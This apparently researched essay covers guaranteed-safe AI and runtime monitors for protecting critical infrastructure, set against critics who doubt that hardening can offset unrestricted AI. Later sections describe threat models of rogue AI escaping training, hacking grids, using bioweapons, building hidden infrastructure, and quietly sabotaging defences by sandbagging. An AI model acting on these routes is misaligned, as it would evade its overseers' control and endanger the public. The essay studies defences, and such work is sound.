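# Guaranteed-Safe AI as a Defence for Critical Infrastructure

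## What guaranteed-safe AI is and what it would protect

Guaranteed-safe AI is artificial intelligence that comes with a mathematical proof, which others can check independently, that it meets a stated safety requirement. In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio, gave the name to a family of methods with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, provided the world behaves as the model describes. The paper proposed these methods as an alternative to the usual practice of testing an AI system, patching the failures found, and releasing it.

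Some of them also want to use such AI on the systems a society most depends on. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen, lists power grids, water supplies, transport and supply chains. She also includes a more speculative scheme to screen synthetic DNA and prepare antibodies against any that looks dangerous.

### A water tank and its proof

In a simplified, hypothetical example, an AI decides when to run the pump that fills a town's water tank, and saves money by waiting until electricity is cheap. The safety specification is that the water must never drop below 100 centimetres, the depth the fire brigade needs.

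The world model is nearly as short. If $h_t$ is the depth in centimetres at minute $t$, then

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + p_t - d_t, \qquad 0 \le d_t \le 2$$

where $p_t$ is what the pump adds (3 when it is running, otherwise 0) and $d_t$ is what the town draws. The pump can also take up to ten minutes to start.

Suppose a gauge reads the depth once a minute, and a fixed rule overrides the AI whenever the reading is below 122, switching the pump on and keeping it on until the tank is back at 200. This satisfies the specification. At the last reading before the rule takes over, the depth is at least 122, so one minute later it is at least 120. The pump then needs up to ten minutes to start, during which the town can draw at most 20, leaving at least 100. After that, the pump adds 3 for every 2 the town can take, so the water rises.

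The proof covers every pattern of demand within the limits, including those nobody has recorded, and it holds however the AI makes its decisions.

The model sets an upper limit on demand rather than predicting it. Ammann calls this *sound overapproximation*, meaning that a model can be as vague as necessary about a quantity, provided that what it does state is true. This leads to caution, so the pump will sometimes run at an expensive hour while the town is asleep. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues, a sceptic objected that the quantities that matter for safety can depend on almost anything, so predicting them may be as hard as predicting the world. A defender of the approach replied that this depends on the specification, since engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given size without modelling everything about the Earth's climate. The defender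 is clearly right about a water tank, but it's much less obvious that the argument holds for a national supply chain.

The guarantee applies to the model, and it holds in the world only as far as the model fits. If a water main bursts and the tank loses 5 centimetres a minute, the tank runs dry even though the proof is still valid. The specification can also be incomplete. The one above sets no maximum water level, so it allows the AI to overfill the tank and flood the street. A specification can limit the probability of an outcome instead of forbidding it outright. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) gives the example of an upper limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been fine had it done nothing.

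A person can find the proof for the tank with a pencil, but may have no hope of finding one for a neural network that keeps a power grid stable. In *Safeguarded AI* (the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's document), Ammann proposes using AI to search for a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The standard example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity a bit like energy that provably keeps falling as the system runs, so the system has to settle down. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, so nobody needs to trust the AI that found it.

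### Which levels of assurance count

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength on a numbered scale, with testing at the lower end. Dalrymple explains that although tests can reveal problems, passing them gives very little confidence about inputs that nobody tried. For example, a thousand simulated days at the tank might never include the heatwave when the pump was slow to start.

Further up, the verifier reasons over the world model instead of sampling the AI's behaviour:

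| Level | What the verifier delivers | What the tank's operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| V6 | An estimate of the risk that approaches the right answer as computing time grows without limit | "Roughly one in a million, and improving" |
| V7 | The same, plus a deliberate search for the worst values of whatever is unknown | "Roughly one in a million, even for the worst demand we could find" |
| V8 | An estimate with a known margin of error after a finite amount of computing | "One in a million, give or take a stated amount" |
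| V9 | A ceiling on the risk that certainly holds within the model, with a certificate | "At most one in a million" |

At V6, the estimate at any given moment may be missing an entire class of failures. More computing makes the estimate more trustworthy, but the operator can't tell how much more it needs. At V9, the operator doesn't have to wait for further computing.

It is a little unclear where a "guarantee" begins. Dalrymple's research programme at first aimed only at sound upper bounds, but later accepted V7, provided that the estimate includes the search for worst cases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* reserves "sound bound" for levels 8 and 9. A water company that hears the word "guaranteed" presumably has V9 in mind, or the absolute "never" of the tank example. The V grade describes only the proof, and world models are graded on a separate scale, so a V9 certificate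 can rest on a model that fits the plant poorly.

### The main controller, the monitor and the backup

The tank already uses what control engineers call the Simplex architecture, which many of these proposals rely on. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a current version. A main controller, which may include large neural networks, does the everyday work. A *runtime monitor* observes the plant and checks whether the conditions for trusting the main controller still hold. When they don't, a *backup controller* takes over, which performs less well but is simple enough to verify. At the tank, the AI is the main controller, the gauge with its threshold is the monitor, and "pump on until 200" is the backup.

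The threshold is 122 centimetres, above the limit of 100, because the monitor must act while the backup can still keep the tank within its limits. *Certified Control* (2021) distinguishes the *safe region*, meaning all the states within the plant's operating limits, from a smaller *recovery region*, from which the backup can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The tank's safe region starts at 100, but its recovery region starts at 120 because the pump is slow, and a monitor that waited for the level to pass the limit would act ten minutes too late. The threshold adds another 2 centimetres to allow for the minute between gauge readings.

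Instead of handing over control, the monitor can act as a *shield*, which rejects or alters single commands and leaves the AI in charge. Zheng and colleagues write that both designs separate capability from authority, since the AI can propose any action but its proposals affect the plant only while the safety conditions hold.

In the standard design, which *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes, engineers verify the backup controller and the switch but not the complex controller. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) dropped the advance proof of the backup as well. Their system checks, while it runs, that the backup could still keep it safe after the next move. They proved that this design is safe, and in a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft it prevented collisions even though the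 neural networks in control occasionally issued unsafe commands.

The AI at the tank saves money on electricity, but the guarantee comes from the gauge and the rule, which would keep the fire brigade supplied just as well with an inattentive human at the switch. If AI makes such a plant safer, it must do so in another way, perhaps by making the models and proofs practical to produce, or by handling a crisis so well that the backup rarely has to step in.

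The monitor also compares what the sensors report with what the world model allows. If the tank's level drops 5 centimetres in one minute, the model's assumption about demand no longer holds, so the proof no longer applies. The monitor can hand control to the backup and call an engineer, but the backup at this tank can't refill it as fast as a burst main drains it either. Dalrymple asks for backups whose guarantees hold in a wider range of situations than the main controller's, and here that would require a bigger pump.

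### Running the plant versus keeping intruders out

People use "verified" for two quite different things, and the arguments about infrastructure often slide from one to the other.

A *verified controller* operates the equipment, and a proof covers the actions it can take. The tank with its AI, monitor and backup is an example. Its world model has to include the pumps, the water and the townspeople.

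A *verified component* is a piece of software or hardware that doesn't run the plant but has been proven to do its own job. For example, engineers might reach the pump over a remote link whose software provably rejects every message without a valid signature. That proof is about the code, so it doesn't require a model of how much water the town uses.

A proof about the controller and a proof about the remote link protect against different things. Dalrymple wanted the programme's specifications to concentrate on harm from within the system. Here, that would be an AI controller leaving the pump off for too long, which a proof about the remote link would not prevent. An intruder who gets through the link and feeds the gauge false readings can empty the tank even if the controller follows its rule perfectly.

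The track records also differ, and the best-known successes belong to components. HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, put formally verified software into real vehicles, including the seL4 microkernel (the small innermost layer of an operating system). According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attack by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. That result is impressive, but it is evidence only about software. Andrew Dickson, a critic quoted at length in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, gives the example of NASA's Perseverance lander, where the guarantee covered whether the onboard software would run as designed but not the physical landing on Mars. Ammann answers partly that the methods can reach physical systems with enough help from AI, and partly that securing all critical software would matter a great deal even if they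 never do. The second part is an argument for verified components, and it would hold even if AI were never used to operate infrastructure.

### The systems at stake, and who threatens them

*Critical infrastructure* is whatever a society's essential services can't do without. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities defines it as any asset, facility, equipment, network or system that an essential service needs. It defines essential services as those that vital social functions, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment depend on. In the US, a 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. These definitions are broad enough to include whole industries. GovCIO Media's *CISA is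 Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has recently moved towards identifying the particular systems whose compromise would do the most harm. That narrower list is more useful to anyone who can produce only a limited number of proofs.

These systems contain *operational technology*, the computers and networks that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The glossary entry *operational technology* (2016) from NIST, the US standards institute, includes both devices that sense the physical world and devices that change it. NIST says they are found in every kind of critical infrastructure. At the tank, the operational technology is the gauge, the pump's controller and the remote link. The company's billing system is ordinary office computing, though an intruder may well start there.

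*Hardening* means changing a system so that attacks on it fail more often or do less damage. *Resilience* is a society's ability to keep vital functions running, or restore them, after an attack or accident. The European directive uses "resilience" for both, from prevention to recovery, but the difference matters when money is short. A verified remote link hardens the tank, while a hand crank on the valve and a fleet of water lorries make the town resilient no matter what emptied the tank.

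The method suits a *bounded domain*, a setting whose possible states, inputs and actions are limited enough for engineers to model them and enforce the limits. *Open-world AI* is general AI that acts through the internet, people and institutions, with no fixed limit on its surroundings. Ammann concedes that the method is a poor fit there. Natural language is so open that a formal specification of a safe chatbot looks intractable, and so does one for problems that depend on what particular individuals decide to do.

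One threat is people who use AI, such as a criminal gang or a hostile state that has a model search the pump's software for flaws. The other is AI that acts against its operators' wishes, which Dalrymple and Ammann both call "rogue". A rogue AI might attack the tank over the network, as the gang would, or it might be the system that the water company installed to run the pump.

Backers of guaranteed-safe AI hold that using it to run and secure vital systems would make society much harder to damage, whether the attacker is a person with AI or an AI that is out of control. Some critics reply that protecting a few systems cannot make up for unrestricted general AI everywhere else. Others accept the goal of protecting infrastructure but think simpler engineering would do it better.

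## The case for protecting vital systems with verified AI

The argument for using guaranteed-safe AI on infrastructure comes from several people with somewhat different aims. Put together at its strongest, it has four premises:

1. Many of the ways to harm a very large number of people at once run through power, water, communications and a few other vital systems.
2. These systems are bounded enough for engineers to model how they behave and to state what must never happen.
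3. Proofs about such systems used to take too much expert labour, and AI makes them cheap.
4. A proof covers every attack in a stated class, while testing covers only the attacks somebody tried.

If all of this is true, verified protection reduces the harm an attacker can do, whether the attacker is a criminal gang, a hostile state or a rogue AI. A water company could also install it without waiting for AI developers to agree on anything.

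### Why start with infrastructure

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the weak cybersecurity of critical infrastructure may be one of the biggest routes to catastrophe in the world today. They argue that using guaranteed-safe AI to secure water supplies, power grids, nuclear plants, dams and communications would greatly strengthen "civilisational resilience" to accidents as well as attacks. Their evidence here is thin, because the passage they quote from the US agency CISA describes how debilitating the loss of such systems would be, but not how likely anyone is to bring them down.

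In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, lists three ways an AI could take over the world: it hacks our computers, it creates a "super-plague", or it persuades us to trust it or to distrust each other. He matches each with a kind of defence. Verified software is an obvious defence against hacking. For the plague, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA and approves a sequence only after verifying that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit. It is much harder to see what anyone would prove to defend against persuasion.

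Dalrymple's 2024 thesis for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives some support to the claim that vital systems are bounded enough to model. It lists what would make a problem suitable for an early demonstration. Scientists should already broadly understand the phenomenon and be able to measure it. Tiny differences in the starting conditions shouldn't ruin the predictions. Someone should already be managing the system by a cruder method, to allow a comparison. Ideally, the only difficulty is that "there's just a lot of moving parts".

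An electricity grid fits this description well. The physics is long established, and operators already balance supply and demand every day. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *David Dalrymple on Safeguarded, Transformative AI*, Dalrymple put the cost of balancing at around £3 billion a year, up from about £500 million ten years earlier, because a grid with a lot of renewable power is harder to balance. But he drew up the criteria to find problems that a research programme could solve soon, so they are a good way to pick a first project but don't show how many other vital systems would qualify.

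### What a proof adds against an attacker

Suppose the remote link to the water tank's pump accepts 64-byte messages, of which there are $2^{512}$. A team that tested a billion a second for a hundred years would cover only about $2^{61}$, a negligible fraction. If only a handful of messages trigger a fault in the link's software, ordinary traffic will probably never include one, but an attacker who has studied the code can send one on the first day.

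Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about AI systems. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. People trying to break a system may find flaws that its testers missed. Statistics from past use can also go out of date. A million miles without a mistake is good evidence about a self-driving car's next million, unless other drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it.

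What Dalrymple wants instead is a statement of this form:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe outcome} \mid C) \le p \quad \text{for every } C \in \mathcal{I}$$

Here $C$ is one set of possible starting conditions for the system, and $\mathcal{I}$ is an infinite family of such sets that the designers consider plausible. Testing checks a finite number of cases, whereas the proof shows that the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most $p$ even if an attacker picks the worst $C$ in $\mathcal{I}$.

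Steve Omohundro, another of the paper's seventeen authors, emphasises the need to specify which adversaries a proof covers. He argues that engineers should design systems so that adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria, such as keeping a cryptographic key secret. For the remote link, the class might be everyone who can send any messages in any order but who doesn't have the signing key and can't break the signature scheme. The proof would then hold against a rogue AI in that class, however clever it is. It wouldn't cover a burglar who steals an engineer's laptop with the key on it, because the burglar would have the key.

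The many protections Omohundro wants include cryptography that withstands mathematical attack, hardware that doesn't leak signals to an adversary's sensors, and social mechanisms that nobody can manipulate. It is hard to see how the last requirement could be stated as a theorem.

A common objection is that no program can verify arbitrary software, a well-known result in computer science. Omohundro replies that engineers don't need to do this, because they can design their own software so that a proof is possible. That seems right for new systems but not for old ones, and Omohundro expects a dangerous transition in which attackers exploit the systems nobody has replaced yet, possibly with great loss of life.

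Engineers can already produce such proofs by hand, but the work is laborious, so they usually do it only when a lot is at stake. Ammann adds that the effort has scaled poorly with the size of the system. The hope is that AI will do most of the work without anyone having to trust it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A program that checks proofs can be as short as a few hundred lines, so people can read all of it. A water company could therefore accept software from an AI it doesn't trust, provided the proof passes the check and proves the right thing.

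One of their examples is replacing old software. An AI reads the existing program, infers what it was supposed to do, and writes a formal specification, which it reviews with the people who depend on the program. Then it writes a new version with a proof that it does the same job and has none of the vulnerabilities that the specification rules out. The review matters because if the AI has misunderstood what the pump software was for, the company will get a program that is proved to meet the wrong specification. Ammann expects this problem to become more important as AI takes over the search for proofs, because what people still have to take on trust is increasingly the specifications and the assumptions behind them. She wants better tools for auditing both.

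Dalrymple and colleagues also think that the method takes less work with use, because developers could reuse good specifications and proof methods, whereas they have to repeat a thorough set of tests for every new AI system. Some parts of the programme, such as verified sensors, remote kill switches and geofencing (which keeps a device within a set area), would be useful even if the most ambitious plans failed.

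### Defence that works whoever is in charge

Buterin approaches verification through a political programme he calls "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. *Defensive acceleration* is the policy of speeding up protective technologies more than harmful ones. The aim is to shift the *offence–defence balance*, which compares the resources needed for a successful attack with those needed to prevent it.

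Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who then stays in power permanently. A central authority can also cause the danger itself, as he suspects happened with Covid, because government-funded research may have started the pandemic. So he wants protection that doesn't rely on "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge. A proof suits this purpose because anyone can check it and it holds no matter who wrote the software. Buterin says formal verification would make Ethereum more secure and society less vulnerable to cyberattacks, "potentially from superintelligent AI".

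His idea of defence is much broader than verified software, though. In 2023, when he first set out the programme, he considered resilient physical infrastructure the most underrated defence of its kind. One reason he gave was that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably result from broken supply chains. Helping people live without long supply chains is a form of resilience rather than hardening, and it doesn't require mathematical proof.

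In a later essay, posted on a forum as *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, Buterin wrote that defensive technology should do more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt down all the wolves. A verified firewall is armour in this sense. It is of little use for attacking anyone, whereas an AI that searches for flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

A water company also needs a reason to pay for this protection. In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to cause a catastrophe. The company would then have a financial reason to secure its pumps even if it never uses AI itself. This is probably the essay's most practical suggestion for getting protection installed, although it would require legislation.

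### How ARIA's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a £59 million public bet on these ideas. Its goal has changed since 2024, when Dalrymple, its first director, wanted to build *gatekeepers*. A gatekeeper is an AI meant to work out the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. He hoped that if a gatekeeper could safely put powerful AI to work in one domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, this would help persuade the world's major players to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers.

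As part of that plan, the players would use the confined AI to strengthen society's defences against rogue AIs until it was safe to release more capable systems. Dalrymple's thesis sets out the incentives in a simplified game. He supposed that the players currently expected the safe route to take 30 years and to earn 3% of what unconstrained AI would. On those terms, nobody would want to cooperate. After a successful programme, they would expect it to take 13 years and earn 6%, and the game would become a "stag hunt", in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do. So in 2024 the programme depended on agreement between AI developers and states, which the case for hardening is supposed not to need.

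In November 2025, ARIA abandoned a central part of the plan, an £18 million award to a single non-profit that would adapt leading AI models for use in gatekeepers. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview with Dalrymple, reports that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. When applications were about to close, he told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the teams, and the agency stopped the process after its chief technology officer suggested doing so immediately.

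Dalrymple proposed putting more effort into the tools for writing and checking proofs, and extending their use from physical control systems to software and hardware. As a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall for connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once used dedicated wires for some of their links but now send that traffic over the internet, where more and more attackers can use AI. Dalrymple cited DARPA's HACMS programme as evidence that verified software can be meaningfully secure. Kathleen Fisher, who had led HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive.

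The firewall is a verified component, whereas the grid-balancing AI of 2024 would have been a verified controller. The firewall is much easier to model, but it won't stop a badly designed controller from blacking out a city.

Dalrymple's explanation in the interview was the pace of AI. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann, who had by then become programme director, added a political one. Timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely", so the programme would work on societal resilience instead. The reorganisation reused some of the old labels, so "Technical Area 2" means different things before and after it:

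| Part of the 2024 programme | What it was for | What ARIA did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical Area 1, "Scaffolding" | Languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Kept and widened it, renamed it "Tooling", and moved the £18 million there |
| Technical Area 2, "Machine Learning" | Adapting leading AI models to build gatekeepers | Cancelled it after a first phase in which up to five teams wrote full proposals |
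| Technical Area 3, "Applications" | Products built on gatekeepers, for example in energy, clinical trials and telecoms | Turned it into a new Technical Area 2 that starts with cybersecurity |

By May 2026, ARIA had committed all the money for tooling but still had some left for applications. It then invited teams to build verified, security-critical software, and a separate team to attack what they built. In early December 2026, ARIA's funding page listed that call as closed, with the winners to be announced "in the coming months". Another call for builders was open, with decisions every quarter.

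To succeed under ARIA's open call, teams must now build software that is ready for real use, with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties and a clear statement of the attacks and assumptions that the proofs cover. They work in eight-week cycles, and a central "red team" attacks each system. This testing is still worthwhile because the attackers may find a way in that the proofs don't cover, which checking the proofs would not reveal.

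Ammann still intends to move on to energy, transport and supply chains as the tools improve, but the programme ends in late 2027, which leaves about a year. She lists a further round of application funding in 2027 as an open question.

### How far its supporters go

None of these people claims that hardening alone is enough.

In 2024, Dalrymple wrote that greater resilience could bring the risk from rogue AIs down "to an acceptable level", but he was counting on the major players to hold back from other uses of superhuman AI in the meantime. On the podcast, he confined the approach to a middle period of perhaps six or seven years, in which AI is too dangerous to release but people can still contain it if they try. After that, he expects AI to be so capable that it would be "hubris" to think of containing it, and that only alignment will help, meaning that the AI itself behaves well in whatever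 situation it meets. In their joint 2024 paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also write that solving the technical problem of AI safety is not sufficient unless the world adopts the solutions.

Ammann promises a "step-change" in societal resilience, which is a more modest claim than an acceptable level of risk. She notes that although nobody has to trust the AI blindly, how much work it can take over still depends on how reliable and well aligned it is. She therefore lists as an open question whether the leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This makes it difficult to protect infrastructure independently of what AI developers do, because a water company would still rely on them to produce models that will do the job, even though it may not need them to sign a treaty.

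Buterin changed his position in response to critics, who argued that if superintelligence was only about six years away, there wouldn't be time to build all these defences, and governments would also have to slow down dangerous AI. He conceded that his 2023 essay had offered no specific way to do that, and in 2025 he proposed two. The first was legal liability for users of AI, as well as for operators who get hacked. If that proved too weak, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. Both measures are meant to allow time to build the defences. He regards them as stopgaps because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today.

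Omohundro, who has the most ambitious plans for proof, made the largest concession when a critic argued in an online discussion that protecting our infrastructure would be a partial solution at best, because a hostile AI could build its own in a hidden place, perhaps underground. He agreed that this was potentially a huge problem. In the long run, he wants all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, with hardware that limits their computing power and controls whether they can copy themselves. To find AIs outside it, he suggests networks of sensors that provably transmit only agreed warnings, so that rival countries could accept them under a treaty. He admitted that he didn't yet understand very well how this would unfold. His plan would also require the worldwide agreement that hardening was meant to make unnecessary, and a single infrastructure for every AI is hard to reconcile with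 Buterin's distrust of central control.

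## The case that a few protected systems cannot offset unrestricted AI

Even its supporters don't expect verified infrastructure to be enough on its own. Critics go further and think that most of the danger lies in what it leaves out. They reason roughly as follows:

1. General AI can do enormous harm without touching any protected system.
2. An attacker may need only one route that nobody has closed.
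3. Defenders have to obey the law, win people's trust and stay within a budget, and attackers don't.
4. Companies and governments will build powerful general AI anyway, because narrow verified tools can't match it.

Critics draw two different conclusions from this. The weaker one is that hardening helps but can't make up for leaving general AI unrestricted. This requires only that some serious routes of attack stay open. The stronger one is that hardening is nearly useless against an AI much smarter than people. This also requires that the AI can find an open route almost regardless of what defenders do.

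### Harm that bypasses the protected systems

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world and kills almost everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that if AI can cure ageing by 2029, it should also be able to produce software without exploitable flaws, at least for "the thing keeping us alive".

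Kokotajlo replied in the comments on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* that a French power grid able to resist superintelligent hacking wouldn't save France. By that point in the story, Consensus-1 has a huge force of robots and drones built in the US and China. France would have to defeat that force, and a verified grid wouldn't change who owns the drone factories. But the example assumes that the AI has already gained most of the power it could gain. Before it has an army, it might need to attack a grid.

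Omohundro's critic pointed out that an AI might also leave everyone else's infrastructure alone and build its own, perhaps even off the planet, using machines that can copy themselves. In the online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post by Andrew Dickson, Omohundro conceded that the risk is highest before all AIs run on his single proven infrastructure, so his plan offers the least protection during the most dangerous period.

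Another commenter in that discussion, who strongly favours verified code, explained why a proof can't simply cover the dangerous AI instead of its possible victims. Proving that a program is secure against attack is difficult but realistic, whereas a proof that it is no threat to anything else would have to account for every system it could reach, including bugs that nobody has found. For example, the program might send a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in an old database server.

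The water company can prove that its tank's remote link rejects every unsigned message, but nobody can prove that a general AI will never send a harmful message to anyone. Verification therefore has to protect potential victims one at a time, and many of them are people, who can't be verified. Dickson gives the example of misinformation in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A chatbot's answer might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so its developer can't know whose mind the world model should include. Dickson concludes that guarantees won't be available for the majority of the AI threats people worry about most.

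A commenter replied that Dickson was attacking a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose much narrower guarantees, such as a guarantee that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. This is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't rebut premise 1, because narrower guarantees leave more harm uncovered.

### Whether one open route is enough

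Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue against hardening in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine governments making every DNA laboratory screen its orders and radically improving internet security, but they doubt that either effort would be thorough. A laboratory in another country might accept a suspicious order for a high enough price, and US regulators are still struggling to fix a flaw in the telephone network that lets foreign spies listen to officials' calls.

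Even if the efforts succeeded, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would then start a religion, buy robots to build a secret laboratory, or, most likely, use a channel that people can't anticipate. They argue that an AI can do harm through any channel that lets it do good.

That principle is too general. The AI at the water tank has a channel that is useful but limited: it can save money on electricity but can't drain the tank, because the fixed rule overrides it before the level gets too low. But engineers could limit it only because they knew in advance which outcomes were bad and how the pump could cause them. The principle is much more convincing for an AI that advises a minister or negotiates contracts, because nothing equivalent to the 100-centimetre line exists for that work.

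In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group concerned with threats to humanity's survival, calls premise 2 the "single domain theorem": if attackers can win in just one domain that is sufficient for takeover, the whole defence fails. The theorem describes when the "Swiss cheese" model of defence, in which each layer has holes but an attack has to get through all of them, fails. In the Observatory's hypothetical example, an AI escapes during training, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to do it again.

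The theorem is close to a tautology, since "sufficient for takeover" already contains the conclusion. The important question is how many domains are sufficient, and the Observatory admits that it is unclear how capable an AI would have to be in any one of them.

A simplified calculation shows why protecting a few systems may achieve less than one would expect. Suppose there are $n$ independent routes to catastrophe, and an attempt on any one of them succeeds with probability $q$. An attacker who can try them all succeeds with probability

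$$P = 1 - (1-q)^n$$

If there are 20 independent attack routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If defenders make five of the routes completely safe, 15 remain and the probability falls to about 54%. This is a real improvement, but a successful attack is still more likely than not.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that the attacker can fail without consequence. If a failed attempt got the AI caught and shut down, it would have only one try, with a 5% chance of success. Catching failed attempts would therefore help far more than fully securing five routes. The formula also leaves out the possibility that attackers move to whatever is still unprotected.

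Buterin argues that strong defences in some areas can compensate for weak ones in others, so one weak domain need not be fatal. He points out that cannons made castles useless, but it isn't clear that warfare as a whole became easier for attackers. A sceptic asked how excellent cybersecurity would compensate for poor protection against engineered diseases. It wouldn't directly, but it would help if the attacker had to hack a laboratory first.

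Buterin himself names three conditions for defence to work in a world like that of *AI 2027*. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. And it must not control what people read and hear so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Verified software helps prevent hacking but does very little about who controls physical security, which Buterin thinks "could go both ways".

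Another reply is that cheap intelligence will let defenders close every route. In *AI Safety Paradox*, Richard Socher divides the defenders' total budget $B_d$ by the cost $c$ of defending against one type of attack:

$$N = \frac{B_d}{c}$$

As $c$ approaches zero, $N$, the number of attacks defenders can prepare for, rises until they can prepare for every possible attack. The argument works best for software, where finding and fixing a flaw takes almost nothing but thought. It works less well for the tank, because a bigger pump requires steel and someone to install it, however cheap intelligence becomes. The argument also assumes that the list of possible attacks is fixed, but cheap intelligence will help attackers find new ones.

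### Law, trust and budgets

Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that well-behaved AIs might fail to stop threats that get past the protected systems. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do.) Attack is easier than defence in many situations, people may not trust their own AGI enough to let it do what is necessary, and the AGI may lack the resources. The only lasting protection may be to prevent dangerous AGIs from existing, which is a much more aggressive task than guarding potential targets.

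Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. The measures he thought might work were drastic. Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. Friendly AGIs could defend the world without being subject to human correction. The survivors of an AI catastrophe could build a massive defence system. He considered all of these unlikely, partly because responsible people are reluctant to use AGI aggressively and because a mistake could be disastrous.

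Byrnes's introductory series on AI safety, in a passage the reader Max Ra quoted in a comment, lists advantages that only out-of-control AGIs have. These AGIs can steal resources, deceive people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts, and they don't have to get different groups of people to agree on a plan.

The Observatory covers the legal side in more detail. A defensive AI's owners are liable for what it does, so it can't spread to hacked servers or hire people with stolen money, as a rogue AI can. The Observatory considers five forms of defensive AI: a private security company, a police force, an army, a security service and a sovereign. If the owner of a dangerous AI refuses to have it stopped, perhaps only a police AI could lawfully intervene, and then only if the dangerous AI was breaking the law. None of these defenders, except perhaps the sovereign, could act against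 an AI that took over without doing anything illegal.

Law-abiding defenders also have advantages, such as public credibility, honestly earned money and the help of the authorities. Governments could also give them more legal room, but this would mean giving up some human control. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre writes that "good" AI could perhaps contain dangerous AI, but only if people gave it so much authority that they lost control themselves.

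This is a strong argument against relying on AIs that pursue other AIs, but a much weaker one against the kind of protection that Buterin compares to armouring sheep. A verified firewall can reject a message without a warrant or authority over anyone else's computer. For a water company, the budget is a bigger constraint than the law.

Willingness to pay for defences is also a problem. In July 2025, Yudkowsky asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why, before AI-induced psychosis appeared, nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of it. He added that even after Covid, the world hadn't shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invested heavily in defences. Both examples concern defences that people could have started on early, though neither involves infrastructure.

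The AI that is supposed to build the defences may be untrustworthy too. Abram Demski, another commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, pointed out that in the scenario all the best AIs belong to one hostile coalition. If a defensive technology stood in their way, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Tom Davidson thought the developers could catch this by having human experts draw up their own list of the 50 most promising defences. If the AI had missed an excellent one, that would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could make a show of funding many defensive projects while neglecting those that would stop it, and that its critics would never be sure enough to act.

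Guaranteed-safe AI has an advantage over most other defences here, since the proof checker would reject a firewall with a backdoor that violates the specification. But the checker can't detect work the AI chose not to do. If the AI reports that it couldn't find a proof, the engineers may not be able to tell whether it was sabotaging them or the problem was too hard.

### Why narrow tools may not replace general AI

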